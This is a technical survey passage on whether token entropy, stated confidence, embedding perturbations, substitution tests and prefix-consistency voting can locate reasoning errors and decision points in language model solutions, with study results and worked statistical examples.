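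A second model can supply information that the first lacks. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two models train on each other's majority answers. For a single problem with two possible answers, a model training alone converges to the correct answer only if it starts with a probability above 0.5. Two models training each other at the same rate both converge to the correct answer if their starting probabilities sum to more than 1. Starting at 0.8 and 0.3 therefore lets the weaker model succeed, but starting at 0.6 and 0.3 makes the stronger model fail when it would have succeeded alone.

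A model may also have information about its errors that ordinary continuations don't reveal. Kim and colleagues cut wrong solutions partway through, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% then reached the correct answer. When the cut came 90% of the way through, continuations without the phrase recovered almost none. The experiment used only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often the phrase would make a correct one wrong. When reasoning models expressed doubt unprompted and with no visible error, GPT-5 judged them to be on a wrong path only 24% of the time.

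## Whether confidence falls at the wrong step in annotated solutions

The most direct test of a step signal uses solutions in which someone has marked the first wrong step. If confidence can replace step labels, it should be lower at that step than at the correct ones. Some researchers find that it is, while others find almost no difference.

Wei and colleagues report the most negative result for token probabilities. They ran five open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on about 2,500 human-annotated solutions from ProcessBench and used the token probabilities to compute an entropy for each step. They discarded everything after the first error, so the comparison was between correct steps and first wrong steps. Their signal was ΔH, the fall in entropy from the previous step, which should be smaller when a step is wrong. The difference in ΔH, measured by Cohen's d (the gap between two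 averages divided by the standard deviation), ranged from −0.02 to +0.12, where 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect. ΔH detected wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that a model's average entropy spiked where its reasoning went from valid to invalid. They collected solutions to school competition problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and split them at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro judged each segment valid or invalid, and people checked its labels. Invalid segments also had higher entropy than valid ones overall (p < 0.001), but the researchers give no AUROC.

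Wei and colleagues measured the change in entropy between neighboring steps, while Zhu and colleagues measured its level. The change is noisier because it combines the random variation of two steps. If neighboring steps vary independently, the noise is √2 times as large, so a d of 0.12 for the change would correspond to about 0.17 for the level. That is still a small effect, so the extra noise explains only part of the conflict.

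Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, tested both step entropy and the change in entropy. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters solved problems from three sets, and a trained PRM labeled the steps. The AUROC of step entropy was 0.61 to 0.72 on GSM8K, 0.55 to 0.64 on MATH-500, and 0.53 to 0.57 on MinervaMATH, which goes up to undergraduate and olympiad level. The change in entropy did worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and problem set. Entropy therefore predicts step correctness somewhat, but least well on hard problems, where solutions with right answers most often contain wrong steps.

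The signal may be stronger at the exact token where the reasoning goes wrong. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) examines the token positions where models typically make mistakes on problems that require many chained steps. Across seven datasets, all four models tested had higher average entropy at these positions when they made the mistake than when they got the token right. In error detection, however, the position that matters isn't known in advance, and averaging entropy over a step hides most of the effect. If one token in a 30-token step has an entropy of 1.0 instead of 0.1, the step's average rises by only 0.03.

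### Locating the error from token probabilities

In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such signals can locate the first wrong sentence. They collected flawed solutions to MATH problems and logic puzzles from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also used two stronger models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each solution, and human checkers agreed with it on 93.9% of the 180 MATH and logic solutions they inspected.

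One of their examples shows why raw token probability can mislead. In a logic puzzle, Claire, the goalkeeper, swaps positions with Alice, the right midfielder. The model writes that Claire is now "left midfielder", giving the wrong word "left" a probability of 0.77 and the correct word "right" 0.22. It later begins a harmless sentence with "At", which has a probability of only 0.25 because "After" and "Now" would have worked just as well. A cutoff on token probability would flag "At" before it flagged "left".

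Wen and colleagues therefore measure how stable each token's probability is. They add a tiny amount of noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the earlier tokens inside the model, and recalculate the probabilities. In the example, the probability of "left" drops from 0.77 to 0.70, while that of "At" barely changes. A second, adversarial version shifts every embedding slightly in the direction that makes the whole response less likely. This version adds 0.28 seconds for a response that takes about 13 seconds to generate, but it requires access to the model's internals.

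An earlier method, *TokUR* (2025), adds noise to the model's weights instead. In one of its examples, uncertainty spikes where a solution reverses a subtraction, writing 7200 − 9600 rather than 9600 − 7200.

The table shows how often the first wrong sentence was among the 10% of sentences that each method rated most uncertain. Flagging sentences at random would catch it about 10% of the time. The ranges cover the different models.

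| Signal | MATH | Logic puzzles | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the sentence | 10–16% | 10–20% | 13% |
| Least likely token in the sentence | 16–21% | 15–27% | 21–23% |
| Highest-entropy token in the sentence | 14–23% | 13–25% | 18–28% |
| Agreement with other sampled responses | 15–21% | 16–31% | not tested |
| Noise in the weights (*TokUR*) | 26–28% | 25–29% | not tested |
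| Noise in the embeddings, adversarial version | 34–45% | 35–42% | 32–36% |

Raw probabilities do better than chance in most cases, but they miss the error about four times out of five. Using the least likely token works better than averaging over the sentence, as the arithmetic of the 30-token step would suggest. Embedding noise roughly doubles the success rate on MATH without labels or known answers, but still misses more than half of the errors. Every solution in this test contained a mistake, so these figures don't measure how often a method would flag an error in a solution that has none.

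Agreement with other responses does poorly here partly because it also flags sentences that follow from the first error. It did much better on factual mistakes. When models wrote biographies of celebrities, agreement across samples had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.89 for detecting false claims, while the embedding methods reached at most 0.68. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts often have little connection to the preceding text, in which case disturbing that text would reveal little about them. A signal that works for reasoning errors may therefore fail on factual ones, and many real solutions contain both.

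*Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a predictor trained to score each step from the activations of a model's attention heads, the components that let the model draw on earlier tokens. Such a predictor may detect errors that raw probabilities miss, but training it normally takes labeled examples.

### Why a significant difference can make a poor detector

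A low p-value shows that right and wrong steps probably differ in average entropy. Whether entropy can be used to identify the wrong steps depends on how much the entropies of the two groups overlap and on how rare wrong steps are.

Suppose a set of solutions contains 10,000 correct steps and 1,000 first wrong steps. Entropy averages 0.30 for the correct steps and 0.35 for the wrong ones, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. Cohen's d is 0.5, much larger than any Wei and colleagues found, and the AUROC is 0.64. The difference in means is 15 times its standard error, so p is far below 0.001. The table shows the results of flagging every step above a certain entropy.

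| Cutoff | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 500 of 1,000 | 3,085 of 10,000 | 14% |
| 0.45 | 159 of 1,000 | 668 of 10,000 | 19% |
| 0.55 | 23 of 1,000 | 62 of 10,000 | 27% |

Flags placed at random would be right 9% of the time. At a cutoff of 0.45, a wrong step is more than twice as likely as a correct one to be flagged, but correct steps are ten times as common, so most flags are still false alarms. A stricter cutoff makes the flags more reliable but misses nearly all the errors.

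With the same number of steps, even a d of 0.12 would give p ≈ 0.0003, but an AUROC of only 0.53. The p-value Zhu and colleagues report could therefore come from an effect as small as the largest one in the ProcessBench comparison. Steps from the same solution also tend to be similar, so a test that treats them as independent can overstate the evidence.

Ma and colleagues found the same thing in real data. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, entropy-based confidence correlated at 0.52 with the PRM's step scores (p ≈ 10⁻⁸⁰) when they excluded steps with middling scores. When they included those steps, the AUROC was 0.61. A cutoff that accepted 95% of the correct steps also accepted 93% of the incorrect ones.

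Finding the first error is harder still, because one false alarm can make the result for a whole trace wrong. In the example above, suppose a program flags the first step whose entropy exceeds 0.45. It passes a flawless ten-step trace only if all ten steps stay below the cutoff, which happens 50% of the time. If the fifth step is wrong, the program finds it only if the first four stay below the cutoff and the fifth exceeds it, which happens 12% of the time. The F1 score is then 19%, and no other cutoff raises it much above 20%.

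Prompted judges are also worse at identifying the first error than at labeling individual steps. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that use tools, the strongest judge labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error 65.8% of the time.

### Stated confidence at the first error

A model can be unsure of its wording but sure of a step, so stated confidence could in principle avoid the problem with words like "At". *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) tested stated confidence on 15,200 attempts at GSM8K and MATH problems by four open models. After each step, the model wrote two percentages: its confidence in that step and its confidence that all the steps so far were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error, using a reference solution and a copy of the attempt without the percentages.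 The analysis covers 2,017 flawed attempts, all on problems that the model solved only some of the time.

| Model | Mean step confidence at the first error | Confidence in all steps so far fell by 10 points or more: first errors | Same drop: comparable correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
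| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The drops are so rare that a program relying on them would miss more than 91% of Llama's errors and more than 98% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence fell more at errors than at comparable correct steps, by 1.23 points on average (p = 0.0001), which is another statistically significant difference with little practical use. The Phi-4 drop rate is based on only 57 errors, because Phi-4 solved most of the problems too consistently for them to be included.

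The models also seem to have treated the two percentages as measures of the same thing. At the first error, the two differed by less than half a percentage point on average. Yet a model that is 95% sure of each of five steps, given the ones before it, should be only 77% sure that all five are correct.

Theron did not compare the percentages with token probabilities at the same steps. The token probabilities may have reflected uncertainty that the models' stated confidence did not, so these results are not evidence against token entropy.

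A second experiment by Theron gives a sense of how accurate an error detector would have to be. He cut traces after a step, inserted a confidence of either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. After a wrong step, the low number raised Llama's success rate from 10.6% to 20.8%. After a correct step, it lowered the rate from 81.8% to 68.8%, because the model often abandoned sound reasoning. Flagging steps in this way therefore helps only if enough of the flags are right:

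minimum share of correct flags = loss after correct steps / (gain after wrong steps + loss after correct steps)

For Llama, at least 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of flags had to be right to avoid making the model worse. The minimum was 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. When the prompt also told the models to recheck their work if confidence fell below 50%, the minimums ranged from 21% to 81%. In the entropy example, only 19% of flags were right at the 0.45 cutoff. That is below every minimum, so flags this inaccurate would make all four models worse with or without the recheck instruction.

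### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they count different steps as wrong. Theron initially counted every step from the first error onward as wrong, and the stated confidence in all steps so far had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60. The step number alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. In a six-step trace with its first error at step 4, for example, steps 4, 5 and 6 all count as wrong, so the step number separates them perfectly from steps 1, 2 and 3. When Theron compared only steps with the same number, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56.

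*FoE* (2026) distinguishes "root" errors, which start a new chain of mistakes, from errors that follow from earlier ones. In its statistical model, root errors are most likely where the entropy of nearby tokens has both a high mean and a high variance. This would be consistent with a few uncertain tokens among many confident ones, a pattern that averaging over the step can hide.

Position may also explain part of the difference that Zhu and colleagues found. More than 85% of the failures in their traces began in the first 30% of the trace. Wei and colleagues found that entropy in the same small DeepSeek model falls over the course of a solution, whether or not the answer is correct. Invalid segments could therefore have higher entropy partly because more of them come early. The spike relative to neighboring segments is harder to explain by position, so it is stronger evidence.

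A similar problem affects whole traces. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports that DeepConf's lowest group confidence ranks them no better than chance once the effect of length is removed.

Whole traces are also easier to tell apart than single steps. On the same ProcessBench solutions where ΔH failed, Wei and colleagues found that average entropy ended lower in correct traces than in incorrect ones for all five models. Averaging over steps removes much of the noise that hides a small effect at any one step. If every step had a d of 0.1 and the noise were independent, the average of 25 steps would have a d of 0.5. The average helps rank solutions but does not show which step is wrong.

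*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports sharper falls in entropy in correct traces from reasoning models on AIME 2024. Kim and colleagues, as described earlier, saw similar falls in right and wrong solutions to the same problems. The choice of model may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues plotted results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base, and Wei and colleagues also found a weaker decline in correct traces from Qwen3 base models on two of their four problem sets. Neither AIME comparison marks where the errors are. Jiang and colleagues also warn against treating falls in entropy as "standalone semantic validators" of steps.

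Zhao found that token-based confidence became less reliable later in a trace. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.186 at the start to 0.312 seven steps later. But Zhao had no step labels, so accuracy here means whether the final answer was correct. Traces with more steps may also come from harder problems, which would widen the gap even if confidence in each step were well calibrated.

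Pooling different problems can also exaggerate a signal, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard problem. Jiang and colleagues combined traces from all the AIME problems before splitting them by final answer. They also show the contrast within a single problem, but one example can't rule out an effect of difficulty. Ma and colleagues also combined steps from different problems, which may have raised their AUROC. Theron's comparison of confidence drops is stricter because it matches each error with correct steps at the same position in other attempts at the same problem.

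The source of the labels probably matters less. On 100 flawed ProcessBench solutions, Theron's judge found the exact first error in 85. If 15% of the steps labeled as wrong were correct, a true AUROC of 0.65 would appear as 0.63, so labeling mistakes on this scale wouldn't make a good detector look useless. A PRM could introduce a different bias if, for example, unusual wording lowers both its score and the model's confidence, because the two would then agree even when the reasoning is sound.

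Studies also define errors differently. Zhu and colleagues called a segment invalid only if its error kept the solution from reaching the correct answer, so a mistake that the model later fixed would count as valid. A model can also write a correct step by luck. Wen and colleagues had models rewrite correct sentences ten times from the same starting point. Among the 10% of sentences with the least likely tokens in each solution, the one that went wrong most often did so in 10% to 22% of its rewrites on average, depending on the model and task. Low confidence in such a sentence counts as a false alarm under ordinary labels, even though the model was at real risk of making a mistake.

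Wei and colleagues calculated entropy with models that had not written the solutions. A step that its author was unsure of may have low entropy under another model, and the reverse can also happen. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to a model's own traces. Three other groups (Zhu et al., Ma et al. and Wen et al.) tested models on traces the models had written themselves, and all three found at least some signal. Their results are more relevant to voting and reinforcement learning, which usually use a model's confidence on its own traces.

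## Whether high-entropy tokens are real decision points

High entropy is a weak sign that a step is wrong, but it might still show where a solution could have gone another way. Such places would be useful for branching a search, dividing a trace into steps or focusing training. Some researchers assume that high entropy marks decision points. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, defines them as the positions where entropy exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues call these positions forking tokens, but they supported the name by changing the sampling temperature at all of them at once, which can't show what any single token does. To test one token, researchers have to change the trace there and check whether the final answer changes.

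### How a substitution test works

In the substitution test described earlier, a program fixes one token, first as the original and then as each likely alternative, and compares the answers that the continuations reach. The token is a fork if the answer distributions differ by more than sampling noise. Fixing the token is essential. Suppose two positions each have two options with a probability of 0.5:

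| Position | Next token | Continuations ending in A | Continuations ending in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "so" | 60% | 40% |
| First | "thus" | 60% | 40% |
| Second | "+" | 95% | 5% |
| Second | "−" | 25% | 75% |

Both positions have an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the program cut the trace at either one and let the model continue freely, 60% of the continuations would end in A. Only fixing the token at each position shows that the second is a fork, because it separates the effect of that token from the effects of tokens sampled later.

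Bigelow and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-3.5 in 2024, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They tried alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations for each. They then used a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in the answer distribution along each trace. At least one change appeared in 27% of traces on GSM8K, 43% on a multiple-choice knowledge test and 63% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, but in no traces on a coin-flip task. Most traces had no abrupt change, whereas Wang and colleagues' entropy cutoff labels a fifth of all tokens as forking.

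These are only the changes in the trace the model wrote. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of finishing a response without drawing a token that greatly shifts the answer distribution. That chance averaged only 13% to 33%, depending on the task, because the small probabilities of many alternative tokens add up over a long response.

Some of those shifts may have been noise. A follow-up paper, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), collected 200 continuations per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models. With that many samples, the answer distribution was smooth along most of the trace and changed sharply at only a few points. With 20 samples, it was hard to tell by eye which changes were real. The real forks were also narrow, so the researchers largely missed them when they tested only every sixteenth token.

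### Resampling after a jump in entropy

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) ran a simpler test in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*. They looked at jumps in entropy from one token to the next, because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision and the jump marks where the uncertainty begins. A model generated one solution to each MATH-500 problem. They then chose five positions from the 10% of tokens with the largest jumps and five from the 10% with the smallest, and sampled 16 continuations from each position.

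Continuations from the large jumps varied more than those from the small jumps. The average edit distance between continuations, as a share of their length, was 0.287 for the large jumps and 0.216 for the small ones. The large jumps led to about 10 distinct final answers in 16 attempts (63%), compared with about 7.5 (47%) for the small jumps.

The model continued freely in this test, so the test can't distinguish a real fork from a choice between "so" and "thus". The 7.5 answers from positions with no real jump probably reflect decisions later in the solution. An earlier cut leaves more of those decisions to remake, and Zhou and colleagues do not describe matching the two groups for position. But the comparison may also understate the effect of entropy, because the low group could include tokens in the middle of an uncertain stretch, which have high entropy but no jump.

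Entropy jumps are better places to restart a solution than random positions, even if many of them aren't forks. The researchers' sampler repeatedly cuts a solution, rewrites the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version based partly on the probability the model assigns it. Cutting at entropy jumps gave higher accuracy than cutting at random in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, by 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points.

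### When the likely tokens mean the same thing

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, found the synonym problem in real responses. Their models had to decide whether two numbers in company reports referred to the same fact. Selecting tokens by entropy flagged a position where the leading options were "company" and "company's", a choice that made no real difference to the reasoning.

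To remove such cases, they took the five highest-entropy positions in each response, tried three alternatives at each, and sampled ten continuations per alternative. A position counted as a fork only if at least one alternative changed the final answer in more than half of its continuations. In one example, the forks included "2024" instead of "2023" and "different" instead of "consistent".

Some connecting words, including "but", "if" and "because", were still common forks in models that had not first been fine-tuned on worked explanations. The same word can therefore be a fork in one sentence and a matter of style in another, so a list of "forking words" can't replace the test.

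The method has a weakness, though, because it never samples continuations from the original token. Suppose a token has no effect, but the model is unsure enough that 40% of continuations differ from the original answer anyway. The chance that more than half of an alternative's ten continuations differ is then 17%, and the chance that this happens for at least one of three alternatives is 42%. If only 20% of continuations differ, the latter chance falls to about 2%. The method will therefore mislabel tokens as forks most often in the responses where the model is least sure of its answer.

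Measuring the importance of whole sentences raises similar problems. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes resampling a sentence and counting only the replacements that differ from it in meaning. Even then, replacing an important sentence once can make it look unimportant, because the model may bring the removed idea back later in the trace. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often do this, and proposes measuring what happens when the idea never returns.

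Entropy can also miss turning points. *ARES* (2025) notes that "but" and "however" may have very low entropy even when they mark a major shift in the argument. Averaging entropy over a short window identified important tokens better than single-token entropy did, but windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal.

Changing which candidate answer a model mentions may not change its final answer either. In an experiment from *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers replaced a model's internal state just before it mentioned a candidate answer with the state from before it mentioned a different one. The model then mentioned that different candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. This evidence is tentative because the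 researchers added the experiment after their planned method failed to change any answers.

### Removing tokens and sentences

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, removed tokens instead of replacing them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to match a larger model's token probabilities, then picked 200 "Rock Tokens" on which the two models still disagreed strongly. They banned each of these tokens in turn from all of the trained model's output.

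On MATH-500, 193 of the 200 bans had no clear effect on accuracy, and seven lowered it. The effect of a ban was almost unrelated to the token's entropy, with correlations of about 0.06. It was also almost unrelated to the token's loss and frequency, with every correlation below 0.07 in absolute value. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the tokens a model needs are not the high-entropy forking tokens.

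The experiment can't support such a strong conclusion. It averages over all of a token's positions, so a word that is a decision point in one sentence and filler in fifty others will look unimportant. A model prevented from writing "certain" may also just write "sure" instead. The measurements were noisy too. The researchers ignored changes smaller than one percentage point, which is roughly the sampling error, and none of the seven effects remained statistically significant after correction for testing 200 tokens. Effects that are mostly noise will correlate weakly with anything. With 200 tokens, a measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.2.

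Some of the tokens probably matter. Across MATH-500 and an instruction-following test, all ten nominally significant effects were harmful, which would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.002).

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which six open models wrote complete traces, then had to answer immediately with only some of the sentences kept. Keeping the highest-entropy sentences preserved less accuracy than keeping random ones for all six models, on both AIME 2025 and a set of logic puzzles, though some of the differences were tiny. When the researchers selected individual tokens instead of sentences, keeping low-entropy tokens beat random selection only in mathematics, where digits tend to have low entropy.

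Deleting text from a completed trace shows which text the model still depends on, not which choices shaped the trace. If a model states in one sentence that it will use induction and carries out the proof in the next ten, deleting the first sentence may do little harm, even though a different choice there would have changed the whole proof.

### Choosing branch points for a tree search

A tree search returns to chosen points in a trace and writes new continuations from them, to raise the chance that at least one is correct. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) compared ways of choosing those points. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote one solution to each AIME 2026 problem. Each method picked four branch points in that solution, and the model wrote four continuations from each point, giving 17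 traces per problem.

PassRate is the share of problems with at least one correct trace. Diversity is the average cosine distance between vectors representing the text of branches from the same point.

| Branch points | PassRate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.0% | 0.080 |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 12.0% | 0.107 |
| Equal intervals | 13.3% | 0.085 |
| Highest-entropy tokens, more than 5% of the trace apart | 14.0% | 0.104 |
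| Early steps that receive the most attention from later ones | 14.7% | 0.087 |
| Highest-entropy tokens, more than 10% of the trace apart | 15.3% | 0.101 |
| Starts of the highest-entropy sentences | 17.3% | 0.105 |

Branching at the highest-entropy tokens produced the most varied text but solved fewer problems than branching at equal intervals, apparently because these tokens cluster together. Branching four times in the same difficult sentence mostly explores the same decision. With high-entropy tokens, 23.6% of pairs of branch points were no more than 5% of the trace's length apart, compared with 12.9% for sentence entropy and 8.9% for random tokens.

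Forcing the tokens apart closed more than half of the gap between token and sentence entropy. Yu and colleagues attribute the remaining two points to sentence entropy finding meaningful decisions better. But AIME 2026 has only 30 problems and they ran the comparison five times, so two points is three successes in 150 attempts. Even the full gap is eight successes, with a standard error of about four percentage points if the attempts were independent.

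A simpler possible explanation for any advantage of sentence-level branching is that it lets the model rewrite a sentence from the beginning, while token-level branching keeps everything before the chosen token. Branching at the start of the sentences that contain the highest-entropy tokens would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

### Forks and errors

The text can vary at a position without changing the answer, and variation in either doesn't necessarily mean the model has made an error there. Two examples from Bigelow and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 help illustrate these distinctions.

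In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer, but gave the result as 9.8. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. In an arithmetic problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". One led to $3,528 and the other to $504. Both were wrong, as the correct answer was 21.

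The table compares these with two examples from earlier sections.

| Position | Can the text vary? | Can the answer change? | Is there an error here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so", "thus" or "hence" | Yes | No | No |
| Parenthesis or "by" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "9" or "8" in the physics answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "cancel" in 15/54, at a probability of 0.98 | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |

High entropy detects the first three but misses the fourth. A substitution test removes the first but still can't distinguish the second from the third. It also flags forks where the model chose correctly. If a model takes the right branch at a fork 70% of the time, flagging that fork as an error would be wrong in 70% of traces. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* points out that high entropy can reflect productive exploration as well as confusion.

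Deciding which branch is wrong requires a known answer or a substitute, which might be the distribution of final answers before the fork. In another of Bigelow and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was its most likely final answer until it named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Almost every continuation then gave the wrong answer. A program could have flagged "Mia" for moving the model away from the answer it had favored. But the same rule would also flag a correct step that moved the model away from a wrong answer it had favored.

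## Whether answers reached from partial reasoning agree

Prefix consistency cuts each trace at 75% of its length and generates only one continuation from there, whereas testing a trace for forks takes many continuations at every token. Iwase and colleagues found that the continuations reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones, so they gave reproduced answers more weight in the vote.

They tested five open reasoning models on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of 100 difficult science problems, and on three mathematics competitions. Correct answers had a higher return rate than incorrect ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, but the size of the gap varied widely. The table shows four combinations, including the best and the worst. The rates are averages over problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

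| Model and problems | Correct answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 | 75.6% | 15.3% | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 0.67 |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.54 |

A single continuation either reproduces a trace's answer or doesn't, so the AUROC is (1 + gap)/2. A gap of 43.7 points gives an AUROC of 0.72.

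In the vote, an answer that appears in both the original trace and its continuation gets a weight of 1. An answer that appears in only one of them gets 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on the version. The 1/2 version is the same as an ordinary majority vote over all the originals and continuations, so only the 1/4 and 1/8 versions give extra weight to answers that appear in both.

The earlier example with three answers, where traces often switched between A and C but rarely to or from B, shows why the bonus matters.

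| Answer | Original traces | Appeared in both | Appeared in only one | Vote with weight 1/2 | Vote with weight 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 40 | 23 | 34 | 40 | 27.25 |
| B (correct) | 35 | 31 | 8 | 35 | 32 |
| C (wrong) | 25 | 8 | 34 | 25 | 12.25 |

A wins the ordinary vote and the 1/2 version, but B wins with a weight of 1/8.

### The two-answer theorem

Iwase and colleagues prove a result for problems with only two possible answers, one correct and one wrong. Let p be the chance that a single trace is correct, and let r_C and r_W be the return rates of the correct and wrong answers. With enough traces, the weighted vote picks the correct answer if and only if

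p > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

When a trace and its continuation disagree, they add the same amount to each answer and cancel out, so only the pairs that agree affect the vote. The correct answer wins when p × r_C exceeds (1 − p) × r_W, where p is the share of traces that are correct, and r_C and r_W are the rates at which continuations of correct and wrong traces return to the same answer. With GPT-OSS-120B's return rates on FrontierScience, p must exceed 0.223 / (0.660 + 0.223), or about 25%, whereas majority voting needs more than 50%. With Nemotron2-9B's rates, the threshold is about 45%.

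The theorem is correct, but its reason for thresholds this low is unlikely to apply to real problems. Suppose p is 30% and GPT-OSS-120B's rates apply. With only two possible answers, the 77.7% of wrong traces that don't return to their answer must switch to the correct one. The continuations would then be right 74% of the time, and a plain vote over them would already succeed.

Real continuations are about as accurate as the original traces. Iwase and colleagues found a significant difference in only five of the 20 combinations, and in four of those the continuations were less accurate. If accuracy doesn't change, as many traces switch from correct to incorrect as from incorrect to correct, so with two answers the threshold goes back to 50%.

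The advantage over majority voting must therefore come mostly from problems with several wrong answers, as in the example with A, B and C. A second theorem gives a sufficient condition for these problems when an answer that appears only once gets no weight. The condition is that the correct answer's share of traces times its return rate exceeds the same product for every wrong answer. This held for 64% of the FrontierScience problems that GPT-OSS-120B got right only some of the time, and for 36% of the problems that Nemotron2-9B got right only some of the time.

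### Comparison with confidence signals

Prefix consistency had the best within-problem AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, it scored 0.72, while no confidence signal in the main comparison scored above 0.57. For Ministral3-14B, self-certainty tended to be higher on wrong traces than on correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.41, but prefix consistency scored 0.65 to 0.76.

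DeepConf's tail confidence did better for GPT-OSS-120B on two of the mathematics competitions. P(True) did better for Nemotron2-9B on three of the four problem sets.

The AUROC comparison favors prefix consistency over token confidence, though, because answer popularity raises the AUROC of prefix consistency alone, and the vote already counts popularity. If every trace were cut at the very beginning, each continuation would be a new attempt. If 60% of attempts gave the correct answer and four wrong answers got 10% each, the return rates would be 60% and 10%, for an AUROC of 0.75. But these rates are just the answers' shares of the vote, so weighting by them could never change the winner.

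The gains are smaller in voting accuracy, which is a better test. With a million tokens per problem, the 1/8 version raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on FrontierScience from 49.5% to 50.8%, and Ministral3-14B's from 14.1% to 17.4%.

The token savings look more impressive. The accuracy of majority voting eventually plateaus, and Iwase and colleagues calculated how many tokens each method needs to achieve 99% of the gain from single-trace accuracy to that plateau. Even with its continuations counted, prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting, and 21 times fewer in the best case.

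The number of tokens saved depends heavily on the accuracy target. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, majority voting took 107,000 tokens to get 90% of the way to its plateau and 2.5 million to get 99% of the way. Prefix consistency needed about half as many tokens for the first target and a twentieth as many for the second. Majority voting improves so slowly near its plateau that even a small advantage in accuracy saves a large number of tokens.

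Prefix consistency had no advantage in some settings. Nemotron2-9B scored 19.9% on FrontierScience with prefix consistency and 20.3% with majority voting. For Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where single traces were already right 90% of the time, prefix consistency needed more tokens than majority voting. For GPT-OSS-20B on Brumo 2025, asking the model whether each answer was right gave 95.1%, compared with 93.1% for prefix consistency.

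Correct answers came back less often on harder problems, while the return rate of wrong answers changed much less. The gap between the two rates is therefore narrower on the problems where majority voting is least reliable, although it stayed positive even where most traces were wrong.

Cutting the trace earlier can widen the gap between the return rates of correct and wrong answers. When the cut moved from 75% to 25% of the trace, GPT-OSS-20B's return rates on AIME 2025 fell from 87.8% to 73.0% for correct answers and from 42.6% to 17.1% for wrong ones. But with the cut at 25%, the model has to rewrite three times as much text, and the closer the cut is to the start, the more each answer's return rate resembles its share of the vote.

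### Following the answer through a trace

Continuing a trace from several intermediate points shows how its likely answer changes. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) split a trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", continued it from the end of each segment, and took the most frequent answer. Across seven open models, this beat the trace's final answer by up to 13.3 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 10 points on AIME 2025. Accuracy fell in a few cases, by up to 6.7 points. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is four problems.

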